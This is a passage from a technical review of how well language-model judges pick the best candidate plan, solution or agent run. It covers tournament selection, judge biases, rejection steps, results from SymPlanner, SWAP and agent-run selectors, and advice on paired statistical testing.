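The right candidate won between 78% and 92% of these matches. The judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, were weaker than the models whose work they judged. The chess results also show that a reader can judge the legality of a single move fairly well when the game is short.

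On Humanity's Last Exam, selection failed on about 13% of problems for both models. But GPT-5.2's pools contained a right answer for only 84 of the 300 problems, and the tournament failed to select one on 38 of those 84. If a pool of 16 has just one right answer, that answer has to win four matches, and with a 78.4% chance of winning each match, it would win all four only 38% of the time. The questions are multiple choice, so some of the "right" candidates may have been lucky guesses with poor reasoning, which would give the judge little basis for preferring them.

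Newer and larger judges can be much more accurate, but accuracy depends heavily on which judge is used. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models on several sets of paired answers. One set, MT-Bench, records which answer people preferred, while another, JudgeBench, records which answer is objectively correct on questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding.

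| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

Llama 3.3 70B scores less than a point below Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, but 30 points below it on JudgeBench, which measures how often a judge picks the correct response. Correctness is usually what matters when comparing plans, and a judge chosen for its agreement with human preferences could be right about it only two times in three.

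A judge's accuracy on single pairs does not establish how well it picks from a whole pool. JETTS, a 2025 benchmark that Guan and Du cite, tests this more directly by having judges select from a pool, comparing every pair of candidates in both orders.

### When every candidate is wrong

On 53 of the 93 HMMT problems, none of GPT-5.2's 16 solutions was right, so the tournament returned a wrong winner. It passed over a right solution on only one of the other 40, so better judges could have added at most one correct answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, 34.3% of problems had no right candidate, and the tournament passed over a right one on another 13.7%, so a better selector could help more.

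If the pool rarely contains a right plan, the system needs a stronger model to write the plans, or more varied plans. If the pool often contains a right plan that isn't chosen, the system needs better comparisons. A few dozen tasks with known answers are enough to get a rough idea of which problem is more common.

Some tasks have no solution, so every plan in the pool will fail. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten such tasks in their tests, which they made by slightly changing solvable ones. In one, they removed the only truck from the city where a parcel had to go. In another, the goal was a tower in which the blocks rested on one another in a circle. The models recognised that the task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. On solvable tasks, they wrongly claimed only once in 1,440 attempts that no plan existed.

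So a pool of plans for an impossible task will probably consist of confident plans that don't mention the problem. Comparing them could make matters worse, because "this one won seven matches" sounds like an endorsement. The models tested were again older ones without extended reasoning, but the test is easy to repeat with a current model by adding a few impossible tasks to the trial set.

### Errors that the candidates share

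Candidates from one model tend to fail in similar ways, as Guan and Du's results for majority voting suggest. A random GPT-5.2 candidate named a legal chess move 57.3% of the time, but the most common answer among eight candidates was legal only 52.7% of the time. Voting should have beaten random choice if the wrong answers had been scattered over many squares, so several candidates must often have agreed on the same illegal move.

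The tournament reached 70% on the same task. Unlike voting, a comparison can catch a mistake even when most candidates make it, as long as at least one avoids it and the judge notices the difference. If all eight candidates make the mistake, no difference between them draws the judge's attention to it.

When plans share an error, it often comes from the task description. Suppose the instructions don't mention that the table has room for only two blocks. Every plan that puts C on the table beside A and B will fail, but the number of moves will decide a comparison between the direct and roundabout plans. The two quadratic-equation plans in SWAP's worked example had a similar problem, because both assumed that a solution existed.

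Generating the plans with different models, or with prompts that suggest different approaches, makes it less likely that they all share a mistake. The comparison prompt can also have the judge list the assumptions all the plans share before it looks at how they differ, and check each one against the task. This takes only a few extra lines, but none of these studies measured how much it helps.

### Fluent plans that don't work

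Sensitivity to small differences helps a judge find a missed factor, but it can also lead the judge to reward style. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech, reports that one judge gave recordings the same score whether or not they had been made louder, but preferred the louder version 59% of the time when it compared the two.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this with text in *The Comparative Trap*. They scored answers alone and in pairs, using MT-Bench, which contains ordinary answers, and a set of pairs in which one answer follows the instructions and the other looks good but doesn't. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

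| Judge | Ordinary answers, alone | Ordinary answers, in pairs | Misleading answers, alone | Misleading answers, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparing answers in pairs worked better than scoring them singly on ordinary answers, but worse on misleading ones. Some of the advantage on ordinary answers may come from ties, because the single scores there were whole numbers, which often tie, while those for the misleading answers were probability-weighted averages. On the misleading answers, the disadvantage of pairs shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points for GPT-4o, so it may be smaller still for current models.

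The judges often chose the worse answer even when they had identified its weakness. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the answer the judge chose. Similarly, the judge in the database case identified the poor check but treated it as minor. Finding a flaw and giving it enough weight are separate skills, and a prompt can help with the weighting by stating which flaws should disqualify a candidate.

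In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The preference changed in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

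A low rate of change doesn't necessarily show good judgment, since a scorer that gave every answer a 7 would never change a score. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also tested accuracy, using answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions. Comparisons and separate scores both usually identified the better answer when the style was plain. When the worse answer sounded more confident, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while separate scores stayed about as accurate as before.

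They also compared answers that followed all the instructions equally well. When judges scored each answer separately, 85% to 93% of pairs received equal scores, but judges comparing the two directly called a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt offered that option. A judge comparing two equally good plans will usually find some reason to prefer one. That does no harm if both plans work, but it does if both fail and the reason sounds like praise for the chosen plan.

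#### Critiques before the comparison

Jeong and colleagues proposed a compromise called PrePair. The model writes a critique of each answer without seeing the other, then reads both answers and both critiques before choosing one. On the misleading answers, PrePair raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1% and GPT-4's from 77.7% to 80.9%, but GPT-4o's by only 0.3 points. On ordinary answers, accuracy fell by about 3 points for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.

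Critiques add only modest extra work to a tournament because each one can be reused in every comparison that includes that plan. Eight plans need eight critiques, no matter how many of the 28 possible pairs the tournament compares. Each critique could list any impossible actions and unmet goals, so that the comparison starts from those instead of from the plan's prose.

#### Newer judges

More recent results are mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of an answer and the verdict on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested answers that had been deliberately padded. Three of its five judges preferred the padded version, Claude tended to prefer the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When one answer was shorter because it was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one, with an accuracy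 of at least 88%. These findings don't contradict each other, since the first concerns natural differences in length and the second deliberate padding, but it would be unwise to assume that a judge is immune to length bias.

Reasoning before the verdict helps at least some models. Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse answer in each pair and found that a small Qwen3 judge scored 83.5 for consistency with reasoning and 73.9 without it. Jeong and colleagues found a mixed effect with older models on the misleading answers. Writing an explanation first raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 29.8% to 38.6%, for example, but lowered the accuracy of all four GPT models.

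All of these studies used answers or recordings, not plans, so the size of the effect for plans is uncertain. A bare list of actions leaves much less room for a confident tone than a software repair with a long explanation. For such repairs, it may be worth removing the explanation or rewriting every candidate in the same format before comparing them. Comparison alone is also a poor safeguard when a plan's author has a reason to mislead the judge.

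### When a model judges its own work

Guan and Du cite earlier research showing that models can recognise their own writing and favour it. A general preference for its own style gives no plan an advantage when the judge wrote all eight plans, but if the pool also includes other models' plans, the judge's own may win more often than their quality warrants.

Their self-judging experiments fit this. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote eight candidates and judged them, and for both models the tournament beat majority voting on all five benchmarks. On HMMT, for example, GPT-5-mini rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. A model can therefore usefully judge its own work, though this result doesn't show whether it would judge another model's work without bias.

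Names can also influence a verdict. Jayarao and colleagues added a sentence attributing an answer to Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert. Their Qwen3 judge was 91% consistent without reasoning and 93% with it, so the label changed some verdicts. Removing model names from agent logs before the comparison is an easy precaution.

Errors that a model makes both when planning and when judging are harder to remove. A model that produces a false step in a plan may also accept that step as a judge, even if it doesn't favor its own style. A judge from a different model family is less likely to make the same mistake, though Guan and Du tested this setup only on Qwen3-8B's candidates and didn't compare it with self-judging.

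### Why winning is no guarantee

A comparison can show which of two plans is better, but not whether either is good enough. If every plan in a pool became worse by the same amount, an ideal judge would still pick the same winner. On HMMT, correct solutions won 82.9% of their matches against incorrect ones, but the final choice for GPT-5.2 was correct on only 41.9% of problems because so many pools contained no correct solution.

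The number of comparisons an answer wins doesn't measure how good it is or how much better it is than the other answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, and also score every answer separately. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet both judges chose the same answer every time for about 30% of the questions. Yagubyan sees this as a sign that comparisons overstate the evidence. It could also mean that some differences were small but real, just as a slightly faster runner can win every race.

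#### Adding a rejection step

A system that can act on a bad plan needs a separate step to decide whether to use the winning plan at all. The best way to decide is with an exact checker or a trial run in a safe copy of the environment. If neither is available, the system can prompt a model to judge whether the plan meets a short list of requirements, with "reject" as an allowed answer.

The value of such a check depends on its error rates. Suppose the winner is right 42% of the time, and the check has the error rates GPT-4 had on ordinary block plans, accepting 85% of right plans and 19% of wrong ones. Out of 100 winners, it accepts about 36 right plans and 11 wrong ones, and rejects about 6 right ones. About 77% of the plans the system uses are then right.

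This is probably too optimistic, because one judge has already preferred any wrong plan that wins a tournament, and another judge may well accept it too. If the check accepted 40% of wrong winners instead, only about 61% of the accepted plans would be right. The error rates should therefore be measured on past tournament winners, not on wrong plans picked at random. Using a different model for the check and leaving out the tournament's explanations should make the two decisions more independent.

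A fixed score is a poor threshold for accepting plans. Girrbach and colleagues found that two of their stronger judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to answers that people or other models had rejected, so a rule such as "accept anything above 7" would let many bad plans through. Scores also varied between runs, and even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. If a score is the only option, the threshold should be based on the scores of plans with known outcomes.

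A narrow vote in the tournament can be a warning that the wrong plan won. Guan and Du found that narrow votes were one of two recurring causes when a right candidate lost. A system could pass such cases to a person or compare the two plans again. But a unanimous vote doesn't prove that the winning plan is good, since five judges can easily agree that one broken plan is better than another.

For plans that run one action at a time, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend an exact check before each action, so that an impossible step produces an error message instead of a failed run. It is not yet known whether the agent would then recover. If the system rejects the whole plan, it should return the error to the model that writes the candidates. After rejecting several pools of candidates, it should report that it has found no acceptable plan.

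## What the experiments on plans and agent runs found

The clearest result on plans comes from block puzzles. In *Deliberate Planning in Language Models with Symbolic Representation*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested SymPlanner on PlanBench, a benchmark in which a robot hand has to rearrange blocks. They randomly drew 20 problems for each of six plan lengths, from 2 to 12 steps, and counted a plan as correct if a separate exact checker confirmed that it was legal and reached the goal.

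With GPT-4.1 as the base model, SymPlanner solved 65 of the 120 problems (54.2%), compared with 33 (27.5%) without contrastive ranking. The table gives the number solved out of 20 at each length, and includes two versions that each lacked a part other than contrastive ranking.

| Steps in the plan | Full system | No comparison | No correction of illegal moves | No symbolic environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
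| 2 | 15 | 9 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 120 | 65 | 33 | 25 | 56 |

A difference of 32 problems is too large to be luck. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 15 to 39 percentage points for the gain. The scores in individual rows are far less certain, because a score near 50% on 20 problems has a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 points. Chance is enough to explain why the full system did better on 12-step problems than on 10-step ones, and why comparison added nothing at four steps.

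Some of the 27-point gain may come from reasoning before choosing rather than from comparing. Xiong and colleagues don't state plainly how moves were chosen once they removed the comparison, but their appendix says the ablation study (the test that removes one part at a time) used the 1-to-10 rating prompt, so separate ratings probably took over. That prompt leaves no room for a written analysis. Having the model write an analysis before each rating would have separated the two effects.

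In the last column of the table, removing the environment led to only nine fewer problems solved, which chance could explain, while removing the correction of illegal moves led to 40 fewer. This is also puzzling, because the correction depends on the environment to detect illegal moves. The version without an environment presumably had some other source of feedback, but the paper doesn't describe one.

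#### Other models and other methods

SymPlanner solved 60 problems with GPT-4o and 25 with GPT-4o-mini. (The paper reports 21.6% for GPT-4o-mini, but its figures by plan length average 20.8%.) GPT-4o-mini solved none of the 10-step or 12-step problems. Each model both proposed and judged the moves, so these results can't show whether the stronger models were better at proposing moves or at judging them.

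With GPT-4.1, the earlier search method Tree of Thoughts solved 10.8% of the problems, and RAP, which searches using the language model's own predictions of each state, solved 24.2%. These results should be compared with SymPlanner's with care, because both earlier methods had a depth limit of 6 while SymPlanner could take 16 steps. RAP solved no problems of 8 or more steps with any model. On problems of up to six steps, where the limit matters less, SymPlanner solved 36 of 60 with GPT-4.1 and RAP solved 29. With GPT-4o, SymPlanner solved 36 and RAP solved 21.

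GPT-4.1 also solved 30 of the 120 problems by writing a single plan after reading four worked examples. SymPlanner without its comparison step solved only 33, even though it searched through many moves and checked each one.

### Which choices can raise SymPlanner's accuracy

Every plan in SymPlanner's finished pool has already reached the goal in the environment. If the environment follows the same rules as the final checker, all of those plans are correct, so the last comparison can't raise accuracy. It might favour a shorter plan, but that wouldn't improve SymPlanner's score on this test.

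The algorithm therefore implies that the whole gain comes from choosing steps, which could be tested with a version that picks the final plan at random. If so, when SymPlanner failed, it probably had no finished plan to choose, because the search had dropped the useful moves.

Small improvements in choosing steps can add up. If a search needs 12 good choices in a row, it finishes 28% of the time when each choice has a 90% chance of being good, and 54% of the time when that chance is 95%. Those figures happen to be close to SymPlanner's totals, but the measured gain doesn't grow steadily with plan length, so real searches evidently don't follow this simple calculation.

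SymPlanner's result is therefore good evidence that a model can recognise which of several legal moves is useful, but almost no evidence about choosing between finished plans. SymPlanner is also not a practical way to stack blocks. Four blocks and a hand can be in only 125 different states, so a short program with the same environment could try them all and solve every four-block problem.

### SWAP and the process reward models

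Xiong and colleagues tested SWAP on six benchmarks. GSM8K covers school mathematics, MATH500 covers competition mathematics, FOLIO and ReClor cover logical reasoning, and HumanEval and MBPP cover writing short programs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | FOLIO | ReClor | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
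| One answer | 76.9 | 27.8 | 60.4 | 57.8 | 60.3 | 58.8 |
| Majority vote over 32 answers | 87.3 | 30.6 | 69.0 | 71.1 | – | – |
| Process reward model, PRM800K data | 89.0 | 34.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Process reward model, Math-Shepherd data | 90.2 | 33.4 | – | – | – | – |
| SWAP without search | 80.1 | 32.0 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| SWAP without fine-tuning | 87.8 | 31.2 | 71.0 | 72.4 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
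| SWAP | 92.6 | 43.2 | 79.2 | 78.1 | 68.8 | 68.0 |

SWAP beat the better of the two process reward models by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 8.6 points on MATH500. With Mistral 7B as the base model, it led by 7.2 points on GSM8K and 3.9 on MATH500. MATH500 has only 500 questions, so the 95% interval for the 8.6-point lead is wide, at roughly 3 to 15 points.

These leads can't be credited to comparison, because the methods differed in other ways. The process reward models ranked 32 finished solutions, whereas SWAP searched step by step and could abandon a bad start early. SWAP also has its predicted states, its list of pitfalls, and a generator that Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned on tens of thousands of solutions for each mathematics benchmark. That generator gives SWAP a head start, since even without search SWAP beat a single ordinary answer by 3.2 points on GSM8K and 4.2 on MATH500.

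#### What the ablations leave open

None of SWAP's ablations replaces contrastive ranking with another selector. Turning off the search lowers scores by 6.6 to 12.5 points, but it removes both the extra candidates and the comparison between them.

The closest thing to a test is the version of SWAP without "state prediction refinement", the step in which the system predicts the result of an action several times and the comparing model chooses the best prediction. Removing this step lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on MATH500 and by 3.2 points on average across the six benchmarks. That result covers only one of SWAP's three uses of comparison, and it doesn't separate the benefit of having several predictions from the benefit of choosing well among them.

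The version without fine-tuning matters most to anyone who hopes to use prompts alone. It scored 87.8% on GSM8K and 31.2% on MATH500, below both process reward models. It beat a plain majority vote by only half a point on each mathematics benchmark and by one or two points on the logic benchmarks. On this evidence, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 gains very little from prompted comparison.

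However, the result may understate how well comparing plans in a prompt works. Xiong and colleagues attribute the lower performance to the lack of training on good solutions, which suggests that the generator was not fine-tuned either. If so, that version had worse candidate plans as well as a worse model comparing them. A fairer test would keep the fine-tuned generator and replace only the comparing model with an untrained one.

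On MATH500, search and selection helped most on problems of intermediate difficulty. Compared with SWAP without search, the full system gained 7.4 points on the easiest of five levels, 16.1 on each of levels two and four, 10.3 on level three, and 4.8 on the hardest. Easy problems leave little room for improvement, and on the hardest ones the model may rarely produce a correct step for the judge to select.

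A flawed plan can also lead to a right answer. Xiong and colleagues checked SWAP's reasoning by hand on 100 FOLIO questions. SWAP answered 81 correctly, but its full chain of reasoning was correct for only 68, so at least 13 right answers involved some faulty reasoning. Such errors would matter more in a plan that somebody has to carry out.

### Choosing among finished agent runs

The July 2026 experiments by Kwok and colleagues come closer to testing selection alone, because the judge sees only completed runs. Terminal-Bench V2 has 89 tasks and SWE-Bench Verified has 500, so the percentages convert to numbers of tasks as follows.

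| | Terminal-Bench V2 | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per task | 5, all by GPT-5.5 | 3, by three different models |
| Random run (pass@1) | 74.0 tasks (83.1%) | 380.7 tasks (76.1%) |
| Selected run | 77 tasks (86.5%) | 391 tasks (78.2%) |
| Perfect selector (oracle pass@N) | 82 tasks (92.1%) | 422 tasks (84.4%) |
| Recovered gap | 3.0 / 8.0 = 38% | 10.3 / 41.3 = 25% |

On Terminal-Bench, the selector gained three tasks out of a possible eight. Based on the published figures, the total from picking runs at random would have a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.5 tasks, depending on how the successful runs were spread across tasks. The gain is 1.2 to 2.4 times that, so it's encouraging but could be chance. On SWE-Bench Verified, the gain is 2.0 to 2.8 times the standard deviation, which is stronger evidence that the selector beats a random pick.

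But a random pick is a weak baseline on SWE-Bench Verified. The pool contains one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, which score 76.8%, 75.8% and 75.8% on their own. Always taking the Opus run would solve 384 problems without a judge. The selector solves seven more, a gain of 1.4 points.

A lead of seven problems could easily be due to chance too. An exact paired test counts only the problems that one method solved and the other didn't. A lead of seven is significant at the usual 5% level only if there are nine or fewer such problems, for example if they split eight to one. The pool's three models probably disagree on many more problems than that, since 84.4% of problems had at least one successful run and no model solved more than 76.8%.

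#### Other agents and other kinds of task

Kwok and colleagues repeated the Terminal-Bench test with two other harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the command line. In Terminus-Kira, selecting among five Claude Opus 4.6 runs gave 79.4%, compared with a leaderboard score of 74.7% for a single run with the same model and harness. In Terminus-2, the selector reached 71.2% using runs from GPT-5.3-Codex, but the baselines came from different models, Opus 4.6 at 62.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.5%. Without a score for a single GPT-5.3-Codex run, we can't tell how much of that lead came from the selector.

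The gain was similar on MedAgentBench, where agents look up patient records and clinical guidelines. Choosing among five runs by Claude Opus 4.8 raised success from 70.2% to 73.3%. Selection helped much more with the weaker Terminus-2 runs from the earlier tournament test, where a round robin among 20 runs gained almost 15 points over picking one at random. A selector has more mistakes to avoid when the pool is larger and the runs are less reliable.

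Kwok and colleagues also compared selectors on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of 300 software bugs, and on two mathematics competitions. The budget is the number of judgments for N candidates.

| Selector | Budget | SWE-Bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 0 | 23.5% | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| Prompted scores, one candidate at a time | N | 29.7% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| V1, in pairs | 3N | 31.0% | 86.0% | 73.3% |
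| LLM-as-a-Verifier, in pairs | 2N | 33.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

Scoring each candidate alone produced about two-thirds of the best gain on the software bugs. Using V1's comparisons led to only about four more solved bugs, with three times as many judgments. Comparing pairs had a much clearer advantage on HMMT. All of these gaps are hard to interpret because the budgets were unequal, and extra judgments might have improved the separate scores too.

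In one of their experiments, which more closely resembles SymPlanner's, the judge chose among several possible actions at each step instead of waiting for complete runs. Going from one action per step to nine raised success from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a test of agents that use tools, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. Choosing steps can therefore help outside block puzzles, though the gain of about four Terminal-Bench tasks is small compared with SymPlanner's 32 problems.

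### Newer results

NVIDIA's report on its own models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes a later use of the same method. Nemotron 3.5 Super produced three runs for each problem and then judged them itself, with six evaluations of each pair it compared. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on SWE-Bench Verified, 2.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 1.9 points on SWE-Bench Multilingual. The gain on Verified is five or six problems, about half the gain Kwok and colleagues found over a random pick. The result is useful support from a second team, but the team is not fully independent because one of Kwok's co-authors also works at NVIDIA.

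Candidates' scores can be close even with a newer judge. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applied the method to runs that Kwok and colleagues had released, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. It covers 36 tasks on which some of the five runs succeeded and others failed. The median gap between scores was 0.049, and on 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02. With gaps that small, a slightly different analysis could change the winner.

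*Apodex 1.1* (2026) lists a score of 92.2% for Claude Opus 5 on SWE-Bench Verified. A perfect selector could have reached at most 84.4% with the three older models, so anyone with access to the newer model would have gained more by switching to it than by comparing the older models' runs. Better selection among several Opus 5 runs could still raise the score, but by at most 7.8 points.

#### Faults in the benchmark

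A ceiling is only as accurate as the tests used to measure it. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, such as overly specific instructions or tests that check too little. Correcting these defects raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking.

These defects could raise or lower the recovered gap. If a faulty test rejects every good run, the task looks impossible and lowers the ceiling. If it rejects only some of them, the judge may pick a good run and get no credit for it. Poor planning may therefore not explain all seven tasks that GPT-5.5 never solved. Buchanan and colleagues released the corrected tasks as version 2.1, and Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, so scores from different versions shouldn't appear in the same table without a warning.

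### How to run such a test

The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is to test selectors on candidates that never change:

1. **Write the pool once and save it.** Every selector then reads the same candidates, and a lucky batch of plans can't favour one of them.
2. **Calculate the random baseline exactly.** For each task, take the share of candidates that are right, then average over the tasks. Drawing one candidate per task would only add noise.
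3. **Add the best simple rule.** If several models wrote the pool, this includes always choosing the strongest model. Pick that model on separate tasks, or the rule gets to see the answers.
4. **Calculate the ceiling.** Read some of the tasks that have no right candidate, to check that their tests work.
5. **Give rival selectors equal conditions.** A judge that scores candidates alone should get the same model, the same criteria, the same chance to reason and the same amount of computation.
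6. **Compare the results task by task.** Keep the individual verdicts as well as the totals, because only they allow a paired interval.

For a system like SymPlanner, a saved pool of finished plans would miss the choices that matter. The tester should instead save the unfinished plans and the possible moves at many steps, and use an exact search program to label the moves that still allow the shortest route to the goal. The tester should then run the complete search with each selector under the same limits.

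#### Why the interval should be paired

Suppose one selector solves 391 of 500 problems and another solves 384. The difference is 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about 5.2 points either way if the scores are treated as independent. But the selectors succeed or fail together on most problems. If the first alone solves 30 problems and the second alone solves 23, comparing them problem by problem shrinks the margin to about 2.9 points. The interval still runs from −1.5 to 4.3 points, so we can't tell which selector is better.

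To find such an interval, a computer can draw 500 tasks at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The recovered gap also needs an interval, and the same procedure works for it. On Terminal-Bench, the typical variation of 1.3 to 2.5 tasks is 16% to 32% of the whole gap, so a recovered gap of 38% there isn't clearly better than 25% on another benchmark.

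Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that a small lead on a leaderboard can mean little. They used exact paired tests to compare each of the top thirty entries on the SWE-Bench Verified leaderboard with the next one down, and none of the 29 pairs differed significantly. On the larger Test version, 14 of 23 pairs differed significantly by the same method.

A selector can only change the outcome on tasks that have both right and wrong candidates, so these mixed tasks are the ones to count when planning a test. If a random pick is right on half of the mixed tasks and the selector is right on 65%, detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 85 mixed tasks. If only a quarter of all tasks are mixed, the full set needs about 340 tasks. A few dozen tasks are therefore usually too few to choose between two reasonable selectors.

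## Reliability compared with trained scoring models

Guan and Du gave a trained scoring model and their prompted judges the same pools of eight candidates. The scoring model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored each candidate separately. The prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared candidates in a knockout tournament. The table shows the number of right answers for every task except strong chess moves, which is scored in pawns.

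| Benchmark (problems) | Candidates by | Skywork | Plain question, once | Plain question, five times | Five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (150) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 146 | 142 | 143 | 147 |
| AIME (150) | GPT-5.2 | 102 | 100 | 104 | 124 |
| HMMT (93) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47 | 44 | 46 | 51 |
| HMMT (93) | GPT-5.2 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 37 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (300) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 130 | 128 | 130 | 149 |
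| Humanity's Last Exam (300) | GPT-5.2 | 35 | 31 | 33 | 45 |
| Legal chess move (300) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 294 | 288 | 290 | 296 |
| Legal chess move (300) | GPT-5.2 | 175 | 178 | 185 | 210 |
| Total (1,686) | Both | 957 | 937 | 960 | 1,059 |
| Strong chess move (pawns) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.107 | 0.051 | 0.093 | 0.166 |
| Strong chess move (pawns) | GPT-5.2 | 1.666 | 1.314 | 1.519 | 1.982 |

Comparison by five aspects beat Skywork in all ten of these settings and on all five benchmarks with Qwen3-8B's candidates.

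Without the aspects, that advantage disappears. Asking the judge "which solution is better?" once per match did worse than Skywork in nine of the ten settings. Asking five times per match did worse in six settings, tied in one and did better in three. Its total across the settings was 960, practically equal to Skywork's 957, while a majority vote's was 951.

So comparison alone isn't enough to beat a trained scorer, and the aspects explain only part of the lead. When the same judges approved or rejected each candidate separately, aspect by aspect, they found 998 right answers, 41 more than Skywork. Comparing the candidates on those aspects added another 61.

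### How firm the differences are

Guan and Du tested whether the aspect method's lead over majority voting and separate approval was statistically significant, using candidates from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The lead was significant in eight of ten settings against majority voting and in seven against separate approval. They did not run these tests against Skywork or the plain question, or with candidates from Qwen3-8B.

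The totals alone show that some of the larger gaps are unlikely to be chance. On AIME with GPT-5.2's candidates, the aspects led Skywork by 124 to 102. Even in the worst case for the aspects, where Skywork solved all 26 problems they missed and they alone solved 48, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time. The lead of 35 on legal chess moves is even less likely to be chance. The lead of one problem on AIME with Gemini's candidates is too small to show a difference by itself.

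Prompting with the single plain question trailed Skywork by at most six problems on any benchmark, so its nine losses suggest a slight disadvantage at most. A better schedule of comparisons than a knockout might remove that disadvantage.

These results also mix the effect of training with other differences between the models. The prompts told GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out their reasoning, while Skywork returns only a number. Skywork was also trained on preferences between answers, which only loosely track correctness. On legal chess moves by GPT-5.2, it picked correctly 175 times, while random selection would have done so 172 times. A reward model built on GPT-5-mini and trained on chess might do far better. The comparison is still realistic for someone choosing between an available reward model and an available commercial model.

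### Robot videos

Kwok and colleagues also tested trained selectors on their 500 pairs of robot videos, where the task is to say which robot made more progress. The prompted judge was Qwen 3.6, a general model with 35 billion parameters that accepts video input.

| Selector | Size | Training on robot data | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, expected scores, eight evaluations | 35B | None | 87.4% |
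| Qwen 3.6, expected scores, one evaluation | 35B | None | 81.5% |
| RoboReward | 8B | About 45,000 episodes | 81.4% |
| Robometer | 4B | About 1 million comparisons | 78.8% |
| TOPReward, based on Qwen 3.6 | 35B | None | 74.7% |
| Qwen 3.6, whole-number scores | 35B | None | 70.8% |

The prompted judge beat RoboReward by six points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points if the two results are treated as independent. RoboReward comes from the same project as the benchmark, so it was tested on the kind of task it was built for.

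But the prompted model is more than four times as large, and nearly all of its lead came from repeating the evaluation. With a single evaluation it did about as well as RoboReward, and with whole-number scores it did worse than both trained models. How the program read the scores therefore mattered more than whether the model had trained on robots.

The trained models could use the same techniques. When Kwok and colleagues used expected scores and eight evaluations with RoboReward, its average error against human ratings fell from 1.11 to 0.72. They report that improvement for ratings of single videos, not for the pairs, so RoboReward might close the gap on pairs if it used these techniques.

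The prompted judge also did better on a second test, but this is weaker evidence. Kwok and colleagues scored each video up to successive points and checked whether the scores rose over time. The rank correlation was 0.966 for Qwen 3.6, 0.877 for RoboReward and 0.780 for Robometer, but a scorer that ranked videos by length alone would get 1. In a similar test on command-line tasks, the correlation was 0.769 even for runs that failed.

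### Models trained to compare

Skywork and RoboReward both score each candidate separately, so a prompted comparison that beats them doesn't show that prompting can replace training, because a trained model can also compare candidates. SWAP's trained model does, although its lead over process reward models has several possible causes. Guan and Du describe PairJudge, a 2025 reward model trained on a dataset of pairwise judgments, PairJudge-432K. It selects mathematical solutions in a knockout tournament. Singh and colleagues trained a version of V1 in which one model learns both to write solutions and to compare them.

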